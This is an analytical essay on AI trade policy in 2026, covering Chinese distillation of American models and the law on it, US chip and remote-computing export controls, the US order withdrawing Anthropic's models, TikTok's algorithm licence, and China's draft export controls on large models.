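The best way to measure how much a developer relies on distillation is to see what happens when distillation becomes harder. OpenAI's February memo suggested that its attempts to block the practice had not eliminated it, and in July *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) argued that the US could not win. By November the American providers were doing better. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described American AI companies and the government as clamping down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

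Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but this person thought new American restrictions on computing power could delay it until 2027.

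The safeguards and whatever else had gone wrong had therefore delayed Z.ai by a month or two before the new restrictions had any effect. That delay matters when a lead lasts only months, but it is much shorter than one would expect if Z.ai could not develop models without answers from American ones. The claim also rests on one anonymous person, and people at a company that is running late often prefer to blame outside causes. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion weights, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

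### What the law forbids

A provider's simplest claim is for breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account accepts the terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, even though the court assumed copyright did not protect the listings. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could restrict the use of answers it does not own. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a website's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying song lyrics. The court held that this was really a copyright claim, which the website could not bring because it did not own the lyrics. A distiller would argue that Anthropic's contract claim is also really a copyright claim, over answers Anthropic does not own.

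Anthropic would also have to collect any damages, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. A company that used other people's names for its accounts might deny that it ever agreed to the terms. But Moonshot is more exposed now that it earns money from K3 on Amazon's cloud, because a successful plaintiff could ask an American court to seize those payments.

Copyright is less promising for the provider. The experts in Shen's article objected that a model's outputs are not copyrighted. They are probably right about text written without much human contribution, since under *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, copyright requires a human author. Providers' terms also usually give customers whatever rights the provider might have in the answers. Even if some answers were protected, training on them might be fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Anthropic itself benefited from that exception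 in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), when a federal judge held that training Claude on books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

A different judge reached the opposite result in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). Ross had used summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool, and the judge held that this was not fair use. Distillation is closer to this case than to training on novels, because the student model competes with the teacher model. But human editors wrote Westlaw's summaries, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce.

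Trade-secret law may fit the complaint best. The weights of a closed model are secret and valuable, and the law forbids obtaining a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. But it expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Asking Claude questions under a real name and inferring how it reasons seems close to reverse engineering. Lying to open thousands of accounts looks more like misrepresentation, though the distiller never obtains the weights, only a model that behaves similarly.

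The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a secret database of life-insurance rates and let the public request individual quotes from it. A competitor used a program to request millions of quotes, enough to recreate part of the database. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that this could be theft of a trade secret even though anyone could obtain a single quote. Anthropic could compare Claude's answers to the quotes. Moonshot could reply that each of Compulife's quotes was a piece of the secret database, whereas Claude's answers contain none of the model's weights.

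Chinese law may also offer a claim. In 2025 China revised its unfair competition law to forbid businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. A foreign company that does not sell its model in China would struggle to win such a case there, especially after the Commerce Ministry's statements.

The US government can act before any of these questions reaches a court. A 2022 law provides for sanctions on foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials need even less to put a company on the Entity List, only reasonable grounds to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. American companies have so far mostly taken their complaints about distillation to Congress and the White House, which can act against a company in Beijing more easily than a judge in California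 can.

### What it does to the price of a licence

Distillation weakens the second premise of the dependence argument, that the home country cannot soon match the foreign model. In the earlier example, developers in the buyer's country matched each generation after eight months, and the buyer lost $3 million a month for each generation it was behind. Without a licence to the newest generation, the buyer would have been two generations behind for the first two months ($12 million) and one behind for the next six ($18 million), so the licence was worth $30 million. If distillation let the home developers match each generation after three months, the buyer would be at most one generation behind, for three months at a time, and the licence would be worth $9 million. A leader that stopped distillation could therefore charge up to $21 million more.

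The leader has to be willing to sell, though. Anthropic could in principle license Claude's answers for training and charge a fee that reflected the value of the resulting model. But it does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that can no longer distil it has nobody to negotiate a licence with. For now, the safeguards keep the technology from Chinese developers without earning Anthropic any fees from them.

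American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early data for fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). K2.5's public licence did not forbid this. But Databricks describes the Kimi models it hosts as "proprietary", and its ban on building competitors specifically covers distillation. Chinese models, like American ones, can now come with such restrictions. A company that accepted Databricks's terms could lose its access for distilling Kimi, which is what American officials accuse Moonshot of doing with Fable.

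Anthropic's restriction is the stronger of the two, because Anthropic can close an account and keeps its weights private. An American developer that dislikes Databricks' terms can download K3 and run it on its own chips. There it can use the full list of probabilities for every token, and no provider can cut it off. Moonshot could prevent this only by keeping its next model's weights private, as it already does for the first days or weeks after a launch. During that time it could refuse access to competitors or charge them for permission to train on the model's answers.

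## American export licences for chips, overseas computing and models

The dependence argument fits a Chinese developer that wants Nvidia's best chips much better than it fits an American company that wants Kimi K3. No Chinese manufacturer makes equally good chips in large numbers or seems likely to soon, and chips can't be downloaded as open models can. Only the fourth premise fails. Nvidia would like to sell, but it needs the US government's permission, so a Chinese company may be unable to buy the chips at any price.

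### Chips shipped to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls on commercial technology. In October 2022 it began to require a licence, which it rarely granted, to ship advanced AI chips to China. BIS now measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the 2022 rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. So Nvidia made two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly.

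BIS dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023, as part of a package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as closing loopholes in the first rules. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only 2,368.

The H200, at about 15,800, is nearly seven times as powerful by this measure. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave Chinese companies a legal way to buy H200s. BIS had presumed that it would refuse export licences for these chips, but it would now consider each application for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips on its merits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed under the old policy.

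The conditions mostly protect American buyers. According to the Federal Register notice, the exporter must certify that the US has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not use up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must show that it has adequate security, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Exporters must also tell BIS about customers who will use the chips remotely.

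The testing requirement also lets the US government charge for export licences. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the US would take 25 per cent of H200 sales to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's manufacturers are mostly in Taiwan, so chips that need testing in an American laboratory must first enter the US. Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on these chips in the same week as the new rule, so Chinese companies that buy H200s indirectly pay the US government for the licence.

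Beijing does not always want its companies to accept such offers. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that a company selling computing power over the internet was not exporting anything (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A developer in Beijing could train a model on chips in Malaysia and download the finished weights.

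Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company based in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. The announcement created confusion about which older requirements still applied, and Quartz (2026) reported questions over whether Chinese companies had used that confusion to acquire Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

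The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, extended the controls to renting. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so Alibaba cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau still does not treat renting out a chip as an export.

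The licence requirement also applies if the data centre's plans change. Suppose a Japanese company buys chips for local customers and later decides to rent them to Moonshot. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this change of use can require a licence, even if the chips have passed to a new owner. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement. Some American export rules ignore a small amount of American content in a foreign product, but this one does not.

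The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so it can apply even when an intermediary operates the chips. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Such an arrangement now falls under the controls if it exceeds the threshold, even if the contract is in the intermediary's name.

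Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warn that BIS made contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so a data centre that stops in time may still have to defend what it did before.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. This applies even if the data centre receiving them has no Chinese customers. But exporters can supply American companies in these countries without a licence if they file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly.

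The examples below assume that all the chips are H200s.

| Arrangement | Does the November rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 100 chips to serve Malaysian hospitals | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| Amazon sends 1,000 chips to its own data centre in Malaysia to serve local customers | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| Amazon later rents those 1,000 chips to Moonshot | Yes, because this exceeds 12 million TPP |
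| A Japanese data centre rents 500 chips to Moonshot and has no other Chinese customers | No, because this is below 12 million TPP |
| A Japanese data centre uses 1,000 chips to recommend products for a Chinese online shop | No, because BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems |
| A data centre in Texas rents 1,000 chips to Moonshot | No, because the chips are not overseas |

*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that both the Biden and Trump administrations had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in data centres in the United States, which is surprising given the purpose of the rule. The US government can more easily inspect or shut down a data centre in Texas than one in Johor, but a Chinese developer that trains a model in Texas can still take the weights home.

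In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

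### What 12 million TPP is enough for

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, or a little over 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s, and reported using 2.79 million chip-hours, equivalent to 57 days with all the chips running. The same training would take 153 days on 760 chips, so a Chinese developer could still train a model like V3 in five months without exceeding the threshold.

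A model like K3 needs far more computing. The calculations in training are roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, it needed

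(104 × 30) / (37 × 14.8) ≈ 5.7

times as much computing as V3. On 760 H200s, that would take about 29 months. A developer that had to train this way would finish several generations behind.

It is much easier to run a finished model within the threshold. One copy of K3 needs about 16 H200s, so 760 chips could run 47 copies. That might be enough for a Chinese developer to serve business customers in one region, though probably not to run a popular chatbot.

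Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between training a model and running it. A Chinese developer might divide the work as Cursor and Fireworks did, running copies of the model in ten data centres, each in a different country and below the threshold, and updating the weights elsewhere. BIS partly anticipated this by counting "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Lawyers will probably ask whether ten data centres that exchange only weights and results meet that definition before the comment period closes on 19 January.

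The rule may also make private licences more attractive to Moonshot. When Moonshot rents Amazon's chips overseas and sells K3 to customers itself, Amazon provides computing to a Chinese company. When Amazon runs K3 for its own customers and shares the revenue with Moonshot, the computing is arguably for those customers, though the words "to or for" leave some doubt. If BIS accepts that distinction, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights can have American companies run its model on chips the developer could neither import nor rent in large numbers, though one that keeps its weights private would have to trust the host with them.

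### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expected this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

Suppose that each new Kimi model is eight months behind the American frontier at release. With a release every six months, the newest Kimi is 14 months behind by the time its successor arrives, and 11 months behind on average. With a release every 12 months, it is 20 months behind by then, and 14 on average. The longer interval would add three months to the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. With less computing for experiments as well as training, each new model would probably be further behind.

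A delay of that size would give an American company even less reason to license a Kimi model rather than wait for an equally good American one. Successful chip controls therefore make American companies less likely to need a Chinese rival's permission.

But the estimate describes the worst case for Moonshot. The rule does not cut off all overseas computing, since data centres can apply for licences, rent out smaller amounts or serve Moonshot from the US. The sources were also anonymous, and people at Moonshot have reasons to exaggerate. A forecast of serious harm supports the company's case against the rule and gives it an excuse if the next model is late. But such a forecast could also worry customers and investors, which makes pure exaggeration less likely. Z.ai's delay to GLM-5.5 is firmer evidence that something has slowed Chinese developers, but it began before the rule took effect.

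After the rule, The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 soon after the rule. Rental prices move for many reasons, so the rule may not have caused all of the drop. If it did, it helped American developers both by taking chips away from their competitors and by making the same chips cheaper for them to rent.

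Enforcement is the main weakness. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and customers can hide who owns them. Stan notes that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. BIS now expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to countries such as Malaysia, which earn money from data centres and have less interest than the United States in keeping Chinese customers out.

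Chinese developers can also turn to chips designed in China, but the third part of the November rule makes it harder to have these made abroad. A factory in Taiwan or South Korea that receives an order for an advanced chip must presume it is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers based in China and other countries that need a licence.

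### Efficiency and openness

Critics of chip controls argue that the restrictions make Chinese developers learn to manage with less. DeepSeek V3 is the best example. The H800 chips used to train it exchanged data slowly, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways of working around this. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so tokens constantly move between chips that hold different groups of weights. DeepSeek limited each token to groups on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. It also had the chips calculate while data was in transit.

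Export controls fairly clearly caused some of this work, because the engineers were solving a problem that existed only because Nvidia had slowed the chip down to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek would have had less reason to do it on H100s. But other savings in V3, such as calculating mostly with 8-bit numbers, are useful on any chip, and American developers want them too. Efficiency also makes up for a chip shortage only briefly if competitors can adopt the same methods. If a technique halves the computation needed to train a model, a developer with ten times as many chips can still train ten times as much.

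The claim that export controls led Chinese developers to release open models is harder to establish. The effect is plausible, because a developer short of chips, as Moonshot was after launching K3, gains more by letting other companies host its model. Publishing weights also lets outsiders with plenty of chips find improvements that the developer lacks the chips to look for.

But the controls applied to every Chinese developer, and the developers responded differently. Moonshot kept its first model closed. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, defended closed models in 2024 and published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 only in mid-2025, after DeepSeek's success. The chip rules had been in force for more than two years by then, so competition from DeepSeek better explains the timing. Meta and the French company Mistral also published weights in 2023, although the controls did not restrict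 their purchases of Nvidia chips.

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that the company's main difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, rather than money. He did not link the ban to DeepSeek's decision to publish its models, which he explained as a way to attract talented people and build a culture of sharing. This explanation is not conclusive, since he may have found it more flattering to talk about culture than about a lack of chips.

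One way to test whether export controls made Chinese developers more open would be to see whether those that lost the most computing became more open than the rest. Counting open Chinese releases before and after the October 2022 controls could not settle the question, because ChatGPT came out the following month and developers everywhere began to publish more models. The November 2026 rule might make a comparison between developers possible, because some rely much more than others on chips overseas. A researcher would still have to account for large groups such as Alibaba, which have both more chips and other businesses that benefit from free models.

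### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Chip controls limit what foreigners can build, but the US has also applied export controls to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Randy Xian of Moonshot said Fable went public on 1 July, so Fable 5 was probably one of the two. If so, some customers had been able to use it before 12 June, and Moonshot could have had access to it for longer than Xian's joke about a record 15 days implied.

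Customers could not have expected this from the government's published plans. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But besides ordering Anthropic to act, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

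The rules on model weights also give buyers little guidance. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) introduced a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced the control. The November 2026 rule removed it from the regulations, five months after the order to Anthropic, so BIS no longer has a published category for model weights.

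This offers foreign customers little reassurance, because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule that would let customers see the criteria and object to them. It did so in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

The order to Anthropic also differed from the chip controls in whom it affected. A hospital in Germany or a bank in Japan could lose a model it was already paying for, although American export policy targets neither country. These customers lost access despite having a private licence from a willing seller, which had not raised its price or accused them of breaking its terms.

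### What foreign buyers could learn from it

The interruption lasted 19 days, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. If being one generation behind costs a buyer $3 million a month, as in the earlier example, 19 days would cost about $1.9 million, plus the expense of moving its software to the older model and back. That is unpleasant but manageable for a company that can afford a frontier model. But customers in June did not know that the newer models would return on 1 July, so a company planning an autumn product launch had to consider that they might not return.

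European institutions already had an example of how American sanctions could disrupt access to software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself, but later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. It apparently judged that it would be safer with software it could keep running without an American company's cooperation.

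Replacing a frontier model is harder than replacing a word processor, but a backup need not be as good as the original. Suppose that losing its main model would cost a company $200,000 a day, and that it expects a 10 per cent chance each year of another 19-day interruption. The expected loss is then

0.1 × 19 × $200,000 = $380,000

a year. Keeping two servers ready to run K3 would cost about $420,000 a year at the rental price assumed earlier, a little more than it could expect to save. It would make more sense to open an account with a company that hosts an open-weight model, test the model regularly and pay only for what it uses. The calculation changes for a hospital or a ministry of defence, which might lose far more than $200,000 a day or be unable to put a price on the loss.

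A Chinese company's service would be a poor backup on its own, since Beijing could interrupt access to it just as Washington interrupted access to Claude. A German bank would be better protected if it had downloaded K3's weights, or the weights of a good enough open model from any other country.

The big American developers' share of the OpenRouter marketplace had shrunk by July, but the June order may not be the reason, because cheap open models had also improved a great deal since January. Purchases by foreign governments and large companies would be a better test of the order's effect. These buyers care more about reliability and seldom use such a marketplace, but they sign contracts for a year or more, so any decision to leave Anthropic or OpenAI because of the order might not affect sales until 2027.

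### Delaying a rival and losing customers

A ban on sales to China costs Nvidia little as long as it can sell every chip it makes, because an American developer will buy the chips that Chinese customers cannot. The January rule reflects this reasoning by requiring exporters to show that Chinese orders will not leave American customers short. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose a sale for each chip it cannot ship to China. The fall in rental prices suggests that Asian data centres could not immediately replace their Chinese customers at the old price.

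Chinese chipmakers gain in either case. Huawei is Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and every developer that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips has a reason to buy Huawei's and adapt its software to them. A developer that has done so may not return to Nvidia even if Washington relaxes the controls. Chinese chipmakers gain from this slowly, while the controls delay Chinese models within months. The controls will therefore appeal more to someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2028 than to someone who expects the competition to last decades. Anthropic and Graylin's disagreement over what kind of race this is largely concerns that difference in timescale.

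The five countries that now need licences have a different grievance. A Malaysian cloud company must apply to Washington for chips, while Amazon can bring the same chips into Malaysia and only has to make sure that the exporter files reports. Malaysian businesses can rent from Amazon, so they still have access to AI, but Malaysian cloud companies struggle to compete. This gives American companies more customers in the short run, but it also gives Malaysia a reason to welcome a Chinese supplier that doesn't ask Washington for permission, if Huawei ever has enough chips to export.

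Export controls on finished models look less favourable to the country imposing them than controls on chips. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet supply enough chips to replace Nvidia's, but customers who lose access to a closed American model can switch within a week to K3 or another open model that is perhaps several months behind. Controls on models therefore do little to limit what most foreigners can do with AI, although they may still be worthwhile for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has, such as advanced hacking, where K3 was far behind.

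Suppose an American developer earns $100 million a month from foreign customers for its best models. A 19-day interruption to all of that revenue would cost it about $63 million. If the customers then permanently moved a fifth of their work to other suppliers as a precaution, the developer would lose another $20 million a month. After just over three months, this second loss would exceed the first.

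The Chinese developer gains much less than the American one loses. A customer that spends $10 million a year on Fable's output at $50 per million tokens would spend $3 million for the same number of tokens from K3 on an American cloud at $15. If Moonshot received 30 per cent, the highest share it reportedly sought, it would earn $900,000. If the customer ran K3 on its own chips, Moonshot would earn nothing, and the customer would keep most of the $10 million and spend the rest on computing. Either way, Anthropic would have $10 million less to spend on training its next model, and the customer's engineers would have learned to build on Kimi.

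## TikTok's algorithm and China's controls on exporting AI

China, like the United States, can stop a deal that both companies want. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, needed the Chinese government's approval to let an American-controlled business use the app's recommendation algorithm, because the technology is on China's list of export-controlled technologies. The deal closed in January 2026. In October, Beijing proposed adding China's largest language models to the list.

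### What TikTok's algorithm does

TikTok picks the next video for each user from millions of candidates. In 2021 the New York Times described an internal document that reduced the choice to a simple formula:

score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play.

The P terms are the probabilities that this user will like, comment on or play the video, and E_playtime is how long the user will probably watch. A trained model predicts these numbers from what the user and similar people have done before. Each V is how much the company values that reaction. The app favours the videos with the highest scores.

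Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a second of viewing 0.1, and ignore the other terms. A video with a 5 per cent chance of a like and 40 seconds of expected viewing scores 4.05. One with a 30 per cent chance of a like and 15 seconds of expected viewing scores 1.8. If the company raised the value of a like to 20 points, the scores would become 5 and 7.5, and the second video would rank higher.

"The algorithm" therefore includes the code, the trained model that makes the predictions, and the values. A buyer that received only the code would have to train a new model, though the records of what American users had watched would help.

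### How Beijing gained a veto

On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, to take effect in 45 days. Microsoft and Oracle were interested in TikTok's American business. Three weeks after the order, China's Commerce Ministry added several AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, one of them was "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", which describes TikTok's algorithm well. ByteDance now needed a licence to sell it.

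CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains that the catalogue has two parts. The first lists technologies that nobody may export, and the second, which is much longer, lists technologies that a company may export with permission.

Other Chinese rules, in force since 2009, set out how a company gets that permission. The company first applies to its province's commerce department, which reviews the application with the province's science department within 30 working days. If they agree, the company receives a letter of intent, which it needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days.

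ByteDance applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for an export license in September 2020, but the TikTok sale never happened. American courts blocked Trump's ban, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021, but the Chinese restriction stayed in force.

### The American law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app available could face a penalty of $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was about $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump, who returned to office on 20 January, then postponed enforcement several times.

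The law treats a company as foreign-controlled if Chinese owners hold 20 per cent or more of it. A sale must also rule out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between the American business and ByteDance. A licence under which ByteDance keeps supplying the algorithm seems hard to square with that requirement. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and in September 2025 Trump decided that this one did.

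A deal was nearly ready that April, but China withdrew its support. Trump said this was because of his new tariffs. Beijing was apparently using its approval of the algorithm as leverage in a wider trade dispute. The two governments reached a framework agreement in Madrid in September. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the agreement included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property, and that the Chinese government would review the technology's export under Chinese law.

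### What the joint venture received

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began work on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance holds 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1 per cent. Most of its seven directors are American.

ByteDance still owns the algorithm and, according to the Chinese officials, licenses it to the joint venture. The joint venture announced that it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data, and that Oracle would secure it in Oracle's American cloud. Retraining changes the model's predictions about each user but doesn't give the joint venture ownership of the design.

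The companies did not publish the licence when the deal closed, so outsiders could not tell how long it lasts, whether ByteDance can end it, or whether it covers later improvements by ByteDance's engineers. If it does not cover them, the joint venture would need ByteDance's consent, and probably Beijing's approval, to use a better version. John Moolenaar, chair of the House's China committee, had warned in September that such a licence could leave the new company relying on ByteDance.

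The payment is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the parties were discussing a licence fee of about 20 per cent of the revenue that the algorithm generated, and that ByteDance could end up with about half of the American profit. For example, if the business had revenue of $20 billion and a profit of $10 billion before the fee, ByteDance would receive $4 billion for the licence. Its 19.9 per cent shareholding would bring it about $1.2 billion of the remaining $6 billion, for a total of $5.2 billion, or 52 per cent of the profit. The final terms may differ, and ByteDance also kept control of TikTok's American advertising and online shopping.

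Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping for approving the deal. Neither government published the approval, so it is unclear whether Beijing licensed only the version of the algorithm that existed in January or future versions too.

### What gave each side its bargaining power

Beijing could refuse to allow the algorithm's export, which would have left the buyers with an app that had millions of users but no system for choosing which videos to show them. The buyers could have replaced the algorithm, though. The American businessman Frank McCourt had offered to buy TikTok without it, and Meta and Google had both built systems that recommend short videos. A replacement might have worked less well for months while users left for Instagram.

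The American government could have shut the app down, and ByteDance would then have lost its whole American business. ByteDance also could not have sold the algorithm to another American buyer without the same Chinese approval, so it had good reason to prefer a minority stake and a licence fee. But Trump clearly did not want to close an app that half the country used, and each postponement made the threat of a shutdown less convincing.

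ByteDance's position also weakened once it handed over the technology. Oracle holds a working copy, so if the joint venture stopped paying, ByteDance could sue or withhold later improvements, but it could not switch the algorithm off.

The TikTok case is poor evidence that American companies will generally need Chinese algorithms. US companies could already recommend videos, but the investors turned to ByteDance because Congress had forced the sale of a business that ran on its technology, and replacing that technology would have been risky. The case is better evidence of what a government can gain by controlling exports. China's restriction helped ByteDance keep ownership of the algorithm, and Beijing could withhold its approval while it negotiated over tariffs.

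### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue. The full notice, in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), lists 23 in AI and the others in medicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. Of the 40 technologies, the ministries would ban exports of 14 and require export licences for the other 26.

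The proposed outright bans on AI exports would be new, since Clifford Chance found none when it surveyed the rules. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), two Chinese ministries would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security. They would also ban the export of high-performance agents designed mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work, and of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code.

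The restricted list matters more to ordinary buyers. It includes AI tools that help find software flaws and, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models with more than two trillion parameters, or weights. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro exceed that limit, with 2.8 trillion each. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used, has about one trillion, and GLM-5.4 is also below the limit. If GLM-5.4 matches much larger models, as Z.ai says, a limit based only on size would miss some capable models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that performance may also count.

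The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). If it does so promptly, foreign companies may need approval mainly for the newest models.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so companies can keep using K3. The ministry would treat publishing a new restricted model as an export, but would normally license it automatically. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson who said this in effect gives the developer permission as soon as it files its report.

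For other ways of selling a model abroad, the ministry considers whether restricted technology leaves China. It therefore treats installing a model abroad differently from using it to answer questions over the internet.

| What a developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves already published weights available | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | An export, with an automatic licence |
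| Installs an unpublished model in its own cloud abroad | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Gives an American cloud company unpublished weights to run | An export, probably with an ordinary licence |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Not an export of the model |

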